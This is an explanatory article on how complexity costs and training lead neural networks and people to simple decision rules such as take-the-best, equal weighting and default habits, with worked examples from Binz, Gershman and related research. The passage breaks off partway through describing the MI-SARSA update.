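# Heuristics in trained AI systems: how complexity costs and training select simple decision rules

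## What counts as a heuristic, and what complexity can cost

A heuristic is a decision rule that ignores part of the available information. Psychologists have long used the idea to explain how people choose, and machine-learning researchers find the same kind of rule in neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples or rewards. A trained network may solve its task with a one-line rule or an elaborate procedure, and knowing which it has learned helps predict its behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Which one it learns depends largely on the cost of complexity, which can come from a penalty someone imposes or from the way training works.

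*Heuristics From Bounded Meta-Learned Inference* (Binz, Gershman and colleagues, 2021) introduces the subject with a choice between two films. The version here adds a fourth feature and some numbers. Film A has the higher rating on a website that the viewer trusts. Film B has a known director, an Oscar and a friend's recommendation. In the viewer's experience, when two films differ in rating, the higher-rated one is better 80% of the time. Each of the other three features points to the better film 60% of the time. Psychologists call this percentage the validity of a feature.

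A *single-cue rule* uses only the most predictive feature, so the viewer watches A. The classic form is *take-the-best*, which goes through the features in order of validity and stops at the first one on which the options differ. An *equal-weighting rule* adds up all the features with the same weight, and B wins by three to one. A *weighted combination* gives each feature its own weight. If the features are independent given which film is better, the ideal weight is the logarithm of the odds that the feature is right, which is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39 for the rating and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 for each of the others. A then wins narrowly, by 1.39 to 1.22.

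If the validity of the three weaker features rises from 60% to 65%, each of their weights becomes 0.62, B's total becomes 1.86, and the ideal answer changes to B. The equal-weighting rule now matches the ideal answer, as the single-cue rule did in the first case. Martignon and Hoffrage, whose result Binz and colleagues report, proved more generally that take-the-best makes the same decisions as the weighted sum whenever each feature outweighs all the less important ones combined.

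Gigerenzer and Gaissmaier (2011), in *Heuristic decision making*, define heuristics as efficient cognitive processes, conscious or unconscious, that ignore part of the information. Binz and colleagues take a fuller wording from them, which adds the goal of deciding faster, more frugally or more accurately than a complex method would. The single-cue rule ignores every feature except one. The equal-weighting rule uses every feature but ignores the information that ratings predict better than Oscars.

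### Why people would use one

On the classical view, a heuristic saves effort but leads to more errors. A person in a hurry accepts some wrong choices in order to read one feature instead of weighing four.

The other explanation is that simple rules can predict better when data are limited. A weighted combination of forty features has forty weights to estimate, while the single-cue and equal-weighting rules, in Binz and colleagues' versions, have one free parameter however many features there are. With few observations, the forty estimates are strongly affected by chance patterns in the sample. Statisticians split a model's expected error on new cases into bias, the error from being unable to express the true pattern, and variance, the error from sensitivity to the particular sample. A heuristic has more bias and less variance than the weighted combination, and variance is usually the larger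 source of error when data are scarce or noisy. Gigerenzer and Brighton (2009) therefore argue in *Homo Heuristicus* that a biased mind that ignores information handles uncertainty more robustly than an unbiased one that uses general-purpose, resource-intensive strategies.

There is good evidence for the effect. Czerlinski and colleagues (1999) compared heuristics with logistic regression, a standard weighted combination, on 20 real-world decision problems, and take-the-best did as well on average. That comparison scored the models partly on the cases used to fit them. When later researchers scored only new cases, take-the-best outperformed all its competitors. Hogarth and Karelaia found that take-the-best and equal weighting both do well when observations are few relative to features. Take-the-best also does well when validities differ widely, and equal weighting when they are similar. Parpart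 and colleagues (2018) doubt that lower complexity explains why heuristics work. They derived heuristics from Bayesian inference with infinitely strong prior beliefs, and concluded that heuristics work because those beliefs happen to fit the environment.

If heuristics save effort, they should disappear when computation takes no effort, whereas if they compensate for scarce data, they should disappear when there is more data. Experiments on people tend to support the effort explanation. Bröder and Schiffer (2003) classified 72% of participants as users of take-the-best under high memory load and 56% without the load. When participants could freely see all the features, most of the studies that Binz and colleagues review found that weighted combinations described their decisions better. A rule's good performance on benchmark problems is therefore weak evidence that anyone uses it.

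### What training a policy means

A *policy* maps what a system observes to what it does. All three film rules are policies. A policy may involve chance, and π(a|s) usually denotes the probability of taking action *a* in state *s*.

A neural network's policy depends on many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The *loss* measures how badly the network is doing during training, and a common choice is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer. *Gradient descent* computes whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the loss, then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. After many such steps on many examples, the loss is low.

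In the film problem, each feature is +1 if it favours A and −1 if it favours B. The model multiplies each feature by its weight, adds the results, and converts the sum *z* into a probability for A with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). With all four weights at zero, the sum is zero and the probability is 0.5. If A turns out to be the better film, one step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves the rating's weight to +0.05 and the other three to −0.05. The sum for the same pair is now 0.2 and the probability of A is 0.55. The step has also made the Oscar's weight negative, so a win now counts against a film. Further examples will correct this, but a learner that saw only a handful would keep the error, which is an example of the variance problem.

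In reinforcement learning, the system has no right answers to learn from, only a score, called the *reward*. It tries actions, and training raises the probability of those that earned a high reward. Neither reinforcement learning nor training on right answers has a heuristic as its explicit target. The single-cue rule is the weight setting [1, 0, 0, 0] and the equal-weighting rule is [1, 1, 1, 1]. Both lie in the same space as every other weighted combination, so something has to make training stop at one of them.

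### Four costs

A *complexity cost* is any penalty a strategy incurs for being elaborate. Four kinds recur in the research, and two of them are measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. An event of probability *p* gives log₂(1/*p*) bits, so learning which of eight equally likely events happened gives log₂ 8 = 3 bits.

**Description length** is the number of bits it takes to write down a model or strategy. In *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights* (1993), Hinton and van Camp proposed penalising it during training. Their reasoning followed the data explanation: a network generalises well if its weights hold much less information than the answers it trained on. They added random noise to the weights and let training adjust the noise level to balance squared error against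 the information in the weights. A weight that works equally well with noise added needs only a rough value, which takes fewer bits to write down.

The measure behind this is the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, which compares a distribution *q* with a reference distribution *p*:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log₂ [q(x)/p(x)]

Suppose the range of a weight is divided into eight equal slots, and the reference distribution, the *prior*, gives each slot a probability of 1/8. If training has to fix the weight in one particular slot, *q* gives that slot a probability of 1, and the divergence is log₂(1 ÷ 1/8) = 3 bits. If any of four slots will do, *q* gives each of them 1/4, and the divergence is log₂(1/4 ÷ 1/8) = 1 bit. If any of the eight slots will do, *q* can match the prior, and the divergence is 0 bits. *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding* (Honkela and Valpola, 2004) sets out the coding argument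 that justifies interpreting the cost function of such a method as the length of an actual message.

**Policy complexity** is about behaviour and leaves the machinery out of account. It is the *mutual information* between states and actions, that is, how much the action depends on the state. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* gives it as

I(S;A) = Σ P(s) Σ π(a|s) log [π(a|s)/P(a)]

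where P(s) is how often a state occurs and P(a) is how often the policy takes an action overall. Take two equally common states, each with its own correct action. A policy that is always right has π(a|s) = 1 and P(a) = 1/2, so its complexity is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. One that is right 90% of the time has a complexity of 0.53 bits, and one that ignores the state has zero. Going from 50% to 90% correct thus takes about as much information as going from 90% to 100%. *The Reward-Complexity Trade-off in Schizophrenia* reads the quantity as the average number of bits required to encode the policy. To *compress* a policy is to make its actions depend less on the state.

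**Size of the weights** usually means the sum of their squares, and *weight decay* is a training penalty on that sum. Weight decay can conflict with a penalty on description length. If two features always agree, the weights [2, 0] and [1, 1] give identical predictions, but their squares sum to 4 and 2 respectively, so weight decay spreads the weight over both features. A description-length penalty with a prior that favours zeros, such as the one Binz and colleagues use, pushes towards a single feature.

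**Computation per decision** is the time, memory or number of steps a strategy uses each time it runs. For a language model that reasons in writing before it answers, a natural measure is the number of tokens (word fragments) it produces. In *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) borrow a distinction from the information theorist Thomas Cover between the bits needed to implement an algorithm and the space, time or effort needed to execute it. They note that in a neural network, limits on the weights restrict implementation, while limits on the activations (the intermediate values computed as the network runs) restrict execution.

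A strategy can be simple by one of these measures and complex by another. The table below compares the three film rules with a fourth strategy, a stored list of the best choice for every possible pair of films. Four yes-or-no features allow 16 films and 256 ordered pairs. The figures assume eight bits per weight, and rules that never choose at random and pick each film half the time.

| Strategy | Bits to write it down | Policy complexity | Work per decision |
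| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-cue rule | 10 (one weight, and 2 bits to name the feature) | 1 bit | 1 comparison |
| Equal-weighting rule | 8 | 1 bit | 6 additions, 1 comparison |
| Weighted combination | 32 | 1 bit | 8 multiplications, 6 additions, 1 comparison |
| Stored answers | 256 | 1 bit | 1 look-up |

The stored list is as fast as anything in the table, but it is by far the longest. With twenty features it would need more than a trillion entries, while the weighted combination would need 160 bits. Conversely, a chess program that follows every line of play to its end is short but would never finish in practice.

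In the policy complexity column, any rule for choosing between two actions scores exactly one bit if it always gives the same answer to the same pair and picks each film equally often, whether it reads one feature or all of them. A penalty on policy complexity therefore gives no reason by itself to prefer the single-cue rule to the weighted one. It discourages responding to the state at all, and the usual way to reduce it is to act more by habit or at random.

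### The price of complexity

Most of the theory has one form:

total cost = performance loss + β × complexity

The weight β sets how much extra loss is worth accepting to save one unit of complexity. In the example with two states, each wrong action counts as a loss of 1, and a policy's total is its loss plus β times its complexity. Changing β alone, with the task held fixed, changes which policy has the lowest total. At β = 0.1 it is the perfect policy, with 0.10 against 0.15 for the policy that is right 90% of the time and 0.50 for the one that ignores the state. At β = 0.3 it is the 90% policy, with 0.26, and at β = 1 it is the policy that ignores the state.

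*Decision, Inference, and Information* describes how, as such a parameter varies, the solutions trace a frontier of best trade-offs, where no policy can perform better without becoming more complex. *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses* plots this frontier as the highest average reward possible at each level of policy complexity. An agent with a fixed capacity can earn at most the reward shown on the curve at that capacity. A strategy on such a frontier is *resource-rational*, meaning that it is the best possible with limited computation or memory.

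Gigerenzer and Todd objected to this way of explaining heuristics. Working out the best strategy under a constraint can take as much computation as working out the best strategy without one, so a mind with limited resources could not do it. Binz and colleagues reply that the optimisation happens beforehand and over a much longer timescale, for instance in evolution, and that individual decisions involve none. This is a hypothesis about people, but it is how a neural network works if its weights stay fixed after training, since the optimisation is done once and each later decision is a single pass through the network.

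A developer can write the formula's second term into the objective, as Binz and colleagues did in bounded meta-learned inference, a model penalised for its own description length. Training can also favour simple functions without an explicit penalty, because of the architecture, the data and the way gradient descent moves through the space of weights. This tendency is known as simplicity bias. If the penalty is explicit, a researcher can set β to zero, retrain the model and see whether the heuristic disappears. Otherwise, the formula is a conjecture about what training does, and testing it means changing the network or its data and measuring the complexity of the function it learns.

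## Penalising the length of the learner: choices between options and exploration

Binz and colleagues used bounded meta-learned inference to study choices like the one between the two films. The penalty in this model applies to the learner, the network that works out how much each feature should count. The results depend on the size of the penalty and on what information about the features is available to the network in advance.

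### A network that learns to compare

Each task is a series of ten choices between two options, each with four numerical features. At the start of each task, the researchers randomly draw a hidden weight for every feature and keep these weights fixed until the task ends. An option's value is the weighted sum of its features plus some noise. For each choice, the learner sees both options, predicts which has the higher value and then finds out which did, but it never sees the values.

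Ten answers are very little data for estimating four weights. According to Binz and colleagues, earlier researchers who trained ordinary networks on similarly small samples found that the networks learned chance patterns and performed worse than much simpler rules. *Meta-learning* can avoid this problem by training a network over many tasks, so that it can learn a new one from a few examples without changing its weights. The network here is *recurrent*, meaning that it reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state of 128 numbers from each step to the next. It stores whatever it learns during a task in this hidden state.

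For each choice, the network first updates its hidden state based on how the previous pair of options differed and which of them was better. From the hidden state it computes an estimate of each of the four feature weights and the uncertainty of each estimate. It then multiplies the estimates by the feature differences of the new pair, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that option A is better. Uncertainty pulls this probability towards one half. If the sum is 2 and the noise in the difference between the two options' values has a variance of 1, the probability is 98% when there is no uncertainty about the weights. If uncertainty about the weights adds a variance of 3, the probability drops to 84%.

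Training repeats this on a million batches of 32 tasks. It changes the network's own weights, of which there are about 52,000, and these stay fixed afterwards. The four feature weights are a separate matter, since the network estimates them afresh in every task. The penalty falls only on the network's own weights:

total cost = average loss over the ten predictions of a task, added together + β × description length of the network's weights

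The main analysis uses β = 0.01, so 100 extra units of length are worthwhile only if they lower the loss on a ten-choice task by more than one unit. The formula does not directly penalise using a feature. If the penalised network ends up using one feature instead of four, that is because such a network takes fewer bits to describe.

### Why the divergence is a length

The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between *q*, which describes how precisely training has fixed each network weight, and the prior, *p*. Hinton and van Camp's *bits-back argument* explains why this divergence is a number of bits. Binz (2021), in *Principles of Human Learning*, presents the argument as a problem of sending a message.

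A sender wants to transmit the right answers to a receiver in as few bits as possible. Both know the prior and the form of the network. The sender can transmit the network's weights, followed by corrections for whatever the network gets wrong. More precise weights leave fewer errors to correct but take more bits to send.

Take again the weight whose range has eight equally likely slots, so that naming one slot takes 3 bits. If any of four slots would do, naming one still takes 3 bits, but the sender can use the choice to deliver some unrelated data. The sender uses the next two bits of that data to pick one of the four slots, then transmits that slot in 3 bits together with the corrections. The receiver decodes the weight and the answers, then runs the same training procedure as the sender and finds that four slots were acceptable. The sender's choice among the four reveals the two bits of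 unrelated data. Subtracting these 2 bits from the 3 used to send the weight leaves a net length of 1 bit, exactly the divergence for this case.

In general, the sender uses log₂(1/*p*) bits to encode the weights and recovers log₂(1/*q*) bits, and the difference is KL(*q*‖*p*) on average. Nobody has to send such a message in practice. The divergence is a theoretical minimum, and the 52,000 numbers may well take up as much disk space after training as before. When β is 1, the total being minimised is the length of the whole message. Any other value changes how much length counts relative to errors.

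The argument works for any prior that both sides know, so the choice of prior determines which networks count as short. Binz and colleagues chose one that favours zeros. Training multiplies each weight by random noise that averages 1, and the penalty falls as the noise gets stronger. Strong noise on a useful weight spoils the predictions, but it does no harm to a weight of zero, because zero times anything is zero. The best solution is therefore to keep the noise low on the weights that matter and set the others to zero. Under the approximation that Binz and colleagues use, a weight with noise of 1% of its size adds about 7.6 bits more to the penalty than one that training has switched off, and a weight with noise of 10% adds about 4.2 bits more. Only such differences are meaningful, because the prior's probabilities do not add up to one and the formula leaves a constant undetermined.

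### Which rule the network ends up with

Binz and colleagues trained the network separately in three environments. In the ranking environment, the features always came in order of importance, but each could count for or against an option. In the direction environment, every feature counted in an option's favour, but their order carried no information. In the unrestricted environment, the features were neither ordered by importance nor guaranteed to count in an option's favour. In all three environments, the features conveyed overlapping information. The researchers set the noise so that an *ideal observer*, a model given the statistical structure of the tasks, would choose correctly 85% of the time by the tenth choice.

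To identify the rule, they took the feature weights that the network had estimated and computed their *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For *d* weights, ignoring their signs, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |wᵢ − wⱼ| / (2d Σᵢ wᵢ)

where the double sum runs over all ordered pairs. With equal weights (1, 1, 1, 1), every difference is zero and so is G. With the single-cue rule (1, 0, 0, 0), six ordered pairs differ by 1, and G = 6/(2 × 4 × 1) = 0.75, which is the maximum for four features. The ideal weights in the film example, 1.39 for the rating and 0.41 for each of the others, give 0.28.

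That last case also shows a weakness of the measure. When features can only favour one film or the other, a viewer with those weights always sides with the rating, and so makes the same choices as a viewer who considers only the rating, although their coefficients are far apart. With continuous features, the two viewers disagree much more often. Binz and colleagues estimate that an experiment with yes-or-no features would need roughly four times as many tasks to tell the single-cue rule from the ideal observer.

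In the ranking environment, the penalised network's coefficients were nearly all close to the maximum. It based its decisions on the top feature alone, though it still had to learn from feedback whether that feature counted for or against an option. In the direction environment, the coefficients were consistently close to zero, which corresponds to the equal-weighting rule. In the unrestricted environment, they covered the whole range, so the network was using different kinds of weighted combinations. A comparison of predicted probabilities supported these results. The network's predictions were closer to the single-cue rule in the ranking environment and to equal weighting in the direction environment, while neither heuristic was closer in the unrestricted environment.

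The most informative comparison is with the same network trained without the penalty (β = 0). It trained in the same environments, so it could also use a ranking or known directions. It tended towards the single-cue rule in the ranking environment and equal weighting in the direction environment, but mainly in the first few choices of a task. Equal weighting is reasonable at that stage, because the information that every feature is good gives no basis for weighting features differently until some results are in. As results came in, the unpenalised network adjusted its weights and stopped using the heuristic, while the penalised network kept using it. The environment alone therefore does not produce a lasting heuristic.

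The penalty alone does not produce a heuristic either, since β was also 0.01 in the unrestricted environment. This is probably because each heuristic is short only if the environment supplies the information it leaves out. When the ranking is known, the best feature is always in the same position, so the network can drop the connections for the rest. When the directions are known, the same equal weights work for every task, so the network hardly needs to learn from feedback. When neither is known, a rule that always uses the same feature will often use an unimportant one, and a rule that adds up all the features will add many of them with the wrong sign.

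The heuristics also lose less accuracy here than one might expect. Binz and colleagues drew the feature weights from a standard normal distribution. Four such weights, sorted by absolute size, average 1.46, 0.91, 0.55 and 0.26. The largest is smaller than the other three combined, so the single-cue rule cannot match the weighted sum on every pair. But with weights of exactly these sizes and unrelated features, it picks the same option in about 80% of pairs once it has the direction of the top feature right. Equal weighting with known directions agrees with the weighted sum in about 84%. A modest penalty on length can outweigh this loss of accuracy.

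The unpenalised network only approximates an unlimited learner. Binz tested such networks on a simpler prediction task, for which the best possible learner has an exact formula. The networks matched that learner with two features, fell only slightly short with four, and were clearly worse with eight. The comparison in the four-feature tasks is therefore sound, but a network's size and training can limit it even when complexity is not penalised. The account also gives no formula for deriving the rule from a description of the environment, so Binz and colleagues had to train a network in each environment and then examine what it had learned.

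### People in the same tasks

The researchers presented the tasks to students in Marburg as sports contests between aliens, so that the features would have no familiar meaning. The screen showed all the feature values at no cost. Most earlier studies had found that people use weighted combinations of features under this condition.

When participants knew how the features ranked, the single-cue rule best described 23 of the 28. When participants knew the features' directions instead, equal weighting best described all 24. The two experiments were otherwise identical, so the hint about the features explains the change of rule far better than a general preference for one heuristic does. People can evidently rely on heuristics even when they have no time pressure and don't have to pay for information or remember it.

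In the experiment without hints, which used four features, only 14 of 23 participants did better than chance, and the researchers could not tell from their choices which strategies they used. The researchers repeated it with two features and found that bounded meta-learned inference, which predicts a weighted combination in this case, best described 22 of 27 people. This is weaker support than the other two results because two features leave less room for strategies to differ, and because the researchers chose the winning model's penalty β separately for each person.

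### Exploring with a limited description length

In the paired comparisons, the learner finds out which option was better whichever one it picks. Often, though, a decision maker finds out only about the option it chose. The standard model of this is the *multi-armed bandit*, named after slot machines. Each arm pays out at random around its own average, and the player tries to win as much as possible in a limited number of pulls. The arm that looks best now is the safer choice, but trying another, which researchers call exploring, may reveal a better one. Calculating the best balance between the two is impossible in practice except in a few special cases, so people and machines need a simpler method.

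*Random exploration* adds chance to the player's choices. *Directed exploration* gives a bonus to the arm that the player knows less about. The psychologist Samuel Gershman proposed a formula that measures how far a player relies on each, for the case of two arms:

P(choose A) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

V is the estimated payout of A minus that of B. RU is the player's uncertainty about A minus the uncertainty about B, and TU is the total uncertainty, the square root of the sum of the two squared uncertainties. The function Φ turns the result into a probability, with Φ(0) = 50% and Φ(2) = 98%.

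Suppose that A seems to pay 2 points more than B, and that the player's uncertainty is 1 point for A and 3 points for B. Then V = 2, RU = −2 and TU = √10 ≈ 3.16.

| Strategy | What it uses | Probability of choosing A |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boltzmann-like | V alone, with w₁ = 1 | 98% |
| Thompson sampling | V/TU, with w₃ = 1 | 74% |
| Upper confidence bound | V and RU, with w₁ = w₂ = 1 | 50% |

The Boltzmann-like player adds the same amount of randomness however uncertain its estimates are. Thompson sampling is also random, but its choices become more consistent as uncertainty shrinks. The upper-confidence-bound player directs its exploration by adding a bonus for the unfamiliar arm, which here exactly cancels A's lead. The Boltzmann-like strategy is the simplest of the three because it is the only one that doesn't need to track uncertainty.

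Binz and Endres (2019), in *Where Do Heuristics Come From?*, trained recurrent networks on two-armed bandits with ten pulls each and penalised the description length of their weights. Under a strong penalty, the networks relied mainly on the estimated difference V. As the penalty weakened, they earned more reward, and their strategy moved gradually towards that of an unpenalised network. Binz and Endres then compared the networks with 44 people who had played the same kind of bandit in a study by Gershman. Different people resembled networks with different penalties, and for 42 of them there was strong evidence that the set of penalised networks described their choices better than a strategy based on V alone. Twenty people were closest to networks with one fairly weak penalty and nine to networks with a penalty four times as large, but nobody was closest to the networks in between, and Binz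 and Endres could not explain why.

A later version of the model covers a wider range of description lengths. In *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning*, Binz and Schulz (2022) set a maximum length instead of a fixed penalty. During training, the penalty β rises while the network is over the limit and falls while it is under, until the length settles at the target. They called the method RR-RL² (resource-rational RL²), after RL², an earlier method in which one reinforcement learning algorithm trains a network to act as another. The limits ran from 1 to 10,000 nats, where a nat is 1.44 bits. If each active weight has noise of 10%, a limit of 100 nats allows about 34 active weights.

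Up to 100 nats, the networks behaved in a Boltzmann-like way with a lot of noise. The average coefficient was only 0.15, so a network would choose an arm that seemed 2 points better just 62% of the time. Above 100 nats, Thompson sampling became increasingly prominent, up to the highest limit. From about 1,000 nats, the bonus for unfamiliar arms also had a small influence. This order fits Binz and Schulz's explanation that a network with very few bits can compute only a rough average of each arm's payouts, while one with more bits can also track how uncertain those averages are.

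They found a similar pattern in a task that separates the two kinds of exploration more clearly. The player first makes four choices that the experimenter dictates and then has either one or six free choices. Exploring is more useful with six choices left, so a player that explores for a purpose should explore more then. Networks with a longer description length increased their directed exploration more than those with a shorter one, but description length made no difference to how much random exploration increased. Somerville and colleagues had found the same two results in 147 people between 12 and 28, with age in place of description length. The effect in the networks was about half as large as in people, however, and people chose at random more often overall. Training the networks on noisier payouts narrowed the gap in effect size but did not close it.

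### When the simple rule is worse than chance

Limiting a network to a short description can make it prefer the worse options. Binz and Schulz also tested their networks on the Iowa Gambling Task, which has four arms. Two arms always pay 100 points but carry occasional penalties that average 125 points per pull, for an average loss of 25. The other two pay 50 points with penalties averaging 25, for an average gain of 25. Networks with long descriptions mostly chose the arms that gain points, while those with sufficiently short descriptions mostly chose the arms that lose points and so did worse than a player who picks at random. Bechara and colleagues had observed the same preference for the losing arms in patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain.

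Binz and Schulz attribute this to the fixed payment being easier to estimate than the penalties. The payment is the same every time, while the penalties are irregular, so a network with few bits relies on the payment rather than the penalties. This rule worked well in training, where Binz and Schulz drew each arm's average payment and average penalty independently from the same range, 0 to 150 points. For any two such arms, the one with the larger payment is better in 75% of cases. In the Iowa task, the arms with the larger payment are always the worse ones. The network had thus learned a *shortcut*, a simple rule that works on the training data but fails when conditions change, and the limit on the network's length made it depend on that rule.

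A learner can also keep its description short by not learning at all. Binz and Schulz note that a task with few choices left calls for less exploration. Suppose, for example, that one arm always gives 0 points, and the other gives either +1 on every pull, with a probability of 0.3, or −1 on every pull. A player who never tries the second arm scores 0. A player who tries it once and stays with it only if it gives +1 has an expected score of 0.3 × H − 0.7 over H pulls. This is negative for one or two pulls, so the best policy is then a fixed rule that ignores feedback. With three or more pulls, trying the second arm is better. Now suppose that the ability to react to feedback adds bits to the description, and that β times those bits is 1 point. The fixed rule is then better for up to five pulls. A network that could learn during a task may therefore come out of training with a fixed rule because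 the task is short, because complexity is heavily penalised, or both.

### Storage, time and prior beliefs

These experiments show that penalising description length can produce familiar heuristics. It is less certain that people use heuristics for this reason, because other explanations predict some of the same rules.

The most obvious alternative is a penalty on time. The penalty in Binz and colleagues' model makes a network shorter to write down, but the network still goes through the same sequence of operations for every decision, so it is no faster unless the software skips the weights that are zero. People whose choices fitted a higher β answered more quickly in all three experiments described above. Binz and colleagues count this in favour of their model, although a penalty on storage, unlike one on time, does not directly explain it.

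Lieder and colleagues (2017) had already derived heuristics from a penalty on time, in work that Binz and colleagues summarise. Their model penalises each step of thought, such as looking at one more feature, and searches for the sequence of steps that best balances winnings against penalties. This produced take-the-best, guessing, and a new strategy that combines take-the-best with stopping once an option is good enough. Binz and colleagues point out that accounts of this kind easily produce rules based on one feature but do not easily produce equal weighting. This is because adding up four features takes more steps than reading one. Yet all 24 participants who knew the directions used equal weighting. That supports a penalty on storage rather than time, at least for people who can take as long as they like.

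Parpart and colleagues' derivation from infinitely strong prior beliefs has the opposite difficulty. According to Binz and colleagues, it easily yields equal weighting but needs an additional decision rule to produce take-the-best. It also needs a different prior for each heuristic, whereas bounded meta-learned inference uses the same prior over the network's weights and obtains both heuristics by changing only the environment.

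Even so, the penalty is closely related to a strong prior. Binz and Endres show that penalising description length with a weight β is mathematically equivalent to Bayesian learning from limited data, where a higher β means less data. In the paired comparisons, a weight of 0.01 per task balances prior and evidence in the way that suits a learner with 100 tasks of experience, although the network trained on 32 million. The single-cue network could therefore model someone with little room to store a strategy or someone with little experience of such choices. Both interpretations give the same objective, so we cannot tell from the trained network which is right. Binz and Endres acknowledge that they still need a method for distinguishing them.

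Storage and time limits are easier to separate because they lead to different predictions about equal weighting. If time is the constraint, people who know the directions of the features should switch from equal weighting to a single feature when they have to hurry. If storage is the constraint, a deadline alone should not change the rule, but a heavier load on memory might. Binz and colleagues propose experiments with mental load as a next step. Binz and Schulz accept that people also face limits on computing time and short-term memory, which a complete model would have to combine with the limit on length.

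## Charging a policy for using information about the state

Bounded meta-learned inference penalises the learner for its length, which simplifies behaviour only indirectly. A developer can also target behaviour directly by penalising policy complexity, which is how much the agent's action depends on the state. This tends to produce defaults, actions that the agent repeats almost everywhere and departs from only where the state matters enough.

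### The best policy at a given price

Consider a single decision, in which the agent sees a state *s*, takes an action *a* and earns an average reward Q(s,a), the value of that action in that state. The objective is

average reward − β × I(S;A)

which is the general cost formula with its sign reversed. Natural logarithms keep the algebra simple, so complexity here is in nats and β is the price of one nat.

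Suppose first that the overall frequencies of the actions, P(a), are fixed numbers. The states then no longer affect one another, and in each state the best policy maximises

Σ π(a|s) [Q(s,a) − β ln(π(a|s)/P(a))]

At the maximum, moving a little probability from one action to another gains nothing, so the derivative, Q(s,a) − β ln(π(a|s)/P(a)) − β, has the same value for every action in use. Solving for the policy gives

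π(a|s) = P(a) × exp(Q(s,a)/β) / Z(s)

where Z(s) is the number that makes the probabilities in that state add up to 1. In reality the frequencies depend on the policy, because P(a) = Σ P(s) π(a|s), and the best policy has to satisfy both equations at once. The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm finds it by computing the policy from the frequencies, then the frequencies from the policy, and repeating this until neither changes. Lai and Gershman (2024), in *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, trace this solution to the information theorist Naftali Tishby and his collaborators.

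The factor exp(Q(s,a)/β) favours actions that are good in the present state. If one action is worth 1 more than another, this factor multiplies the odds in its favour by 148 when β is 0.2, but only by 2.7 when β is 1. The factor P(a) favours whatever the agent does most often across all states. It matters little when the charge for information, β, is small, and decides almost everything when β is large. The economists Matějka and McKay derived the same rule in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* for a person who can study the options before choosing but loses some utility by doing so. That person's choice depends on their prior beliefs as well as on the true payoffs.

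### When a habit is optimal

Suppose that one state occurs 90% of the time and another 10%. Each has its own correct action, which earns 1, and the wrong action earns 0. Let *K* stand for exp(1/β) and *f* for the overall frequency of the common state's action. If the agent uses both actions, the two equations above require that

f = (0.9K − 0.1) / (K − 1)

As β rises, *K* falls and *f* rises. *f* reaches 1 when *K* = 9, which means β = 1/ln 9, or about 0.455. At any higher β, the formula would put *f* above 1, which is impossible. The objective has a single peak as *f* varies, so the best available choice is then *f* = 1. When β is at least 1/ln 9, the exact optimum is therefore to take the common action every time, regardless of the state.

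| Price β | Correct in the common state | Correct in the rare state | Average reward | Complexity (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Close to 0 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 99.9% | 94% | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 99.7% | 68% | 0.97 | 0.18 |
| 0.4 | 99.8% | 26% | 0.92 | 0.06 |
| 0.455 or more | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | 0 |

Below the threshold, the agent distinguishes the states imperfectly and makes nearly all its mistakes in the rare state. At β = 0.3, this policy is worth 0.913 after the penalty, compared with 0.902 for perfect behaviour and 0.900 for the habit.

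An agent that leaves out the factor P(a) follows the ordinary *softmax* rule, which makes each action's probability proportional to exp(value/β). At β = 0.455 it is right 90% of the time in each state, so its average reward is 0.90, the same as the habit's. But its actions carry 0.15 nats of information about the state without increasing its reward above the habit's. *Action subsampling supports policy compression in large action spaces* describes the same contrast at the extreme, where a very large penalty on information pushes softmax toward random choice and the optimal policy toward repeating one action.

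A policy that follows this habit also never takes the rare action, which is a general effect of such penalties. *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice* (Caplin, Dean and Leahy, 2016) shows that a cost on information leads a decision maker to consider only some of the available options.

The value of β at which this happens depends on the task. If the common state occurs 99% of the time, the habit is optimal from β = 0.22. If the two states are equally common, the habit is not optimal at any finite β, and raising β only makes the policy more random. (In the earlier example with two equally common states, ignoring the state was only the best of the three policies compared.) The threshold also depends on the rewards. If the correct action in the rare state earns 5 instead of 1, β has to reach about 5.4 before the agent should ignore that state.

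Lai and Gershman tested for a bias toward frequent actions in 200 people, who learned by trial and error which of three keys to press for each of three pictures. In one condition, one picture appeared 60% of the time and the others 20% each. On the rare pictures, people pressed the frequent picture's key more often than the other wrong key, although both wrong keys were rewarded equally. This effect was small, but it was larger in a task where one key was correct for all three pictures and two of the pictures also had a second correct key. For those two pictures, people preferred the shared key, even though the other correct key was just as certain to be rewarded.

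With a time limit of one second instead of two, participants used less complex policies and preferred the frequent action more strongly. For learned responses like these, time therefore seems to be part of the reason for the penalty on complexity. Lai and Gershman note that they did not separate learning a policy from carrying it out, so the deadline could have affected either. Most participants also earned less than the best possible reward for their level of complexity, so the penalty explains only some of their errors.

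### Habits in a sequence of decisions

When one action leads to the next state, an agent can rarely calculate the optimal policy directly and has to learn it. Wu and Sims (2026), in *Policy Complexity, Reaction Time, and Bounded Rationality in Reinforcement Learning*, published in September, do this with an algorithm they call MI-SARSA. It adds a penalty on mutual information to SARSA, a standard method whose name comes from the five things it learns from at each step: state, action, reward, next state and next action. The agent keeps a table of action values and a running average *p(a)* of how often it has taken each action. After each step it computes a reduced reward and uses that to correct the table:

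r̂ = r − β [ln π(a|s) − ln p(a)]

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α [r̂ + γQ(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

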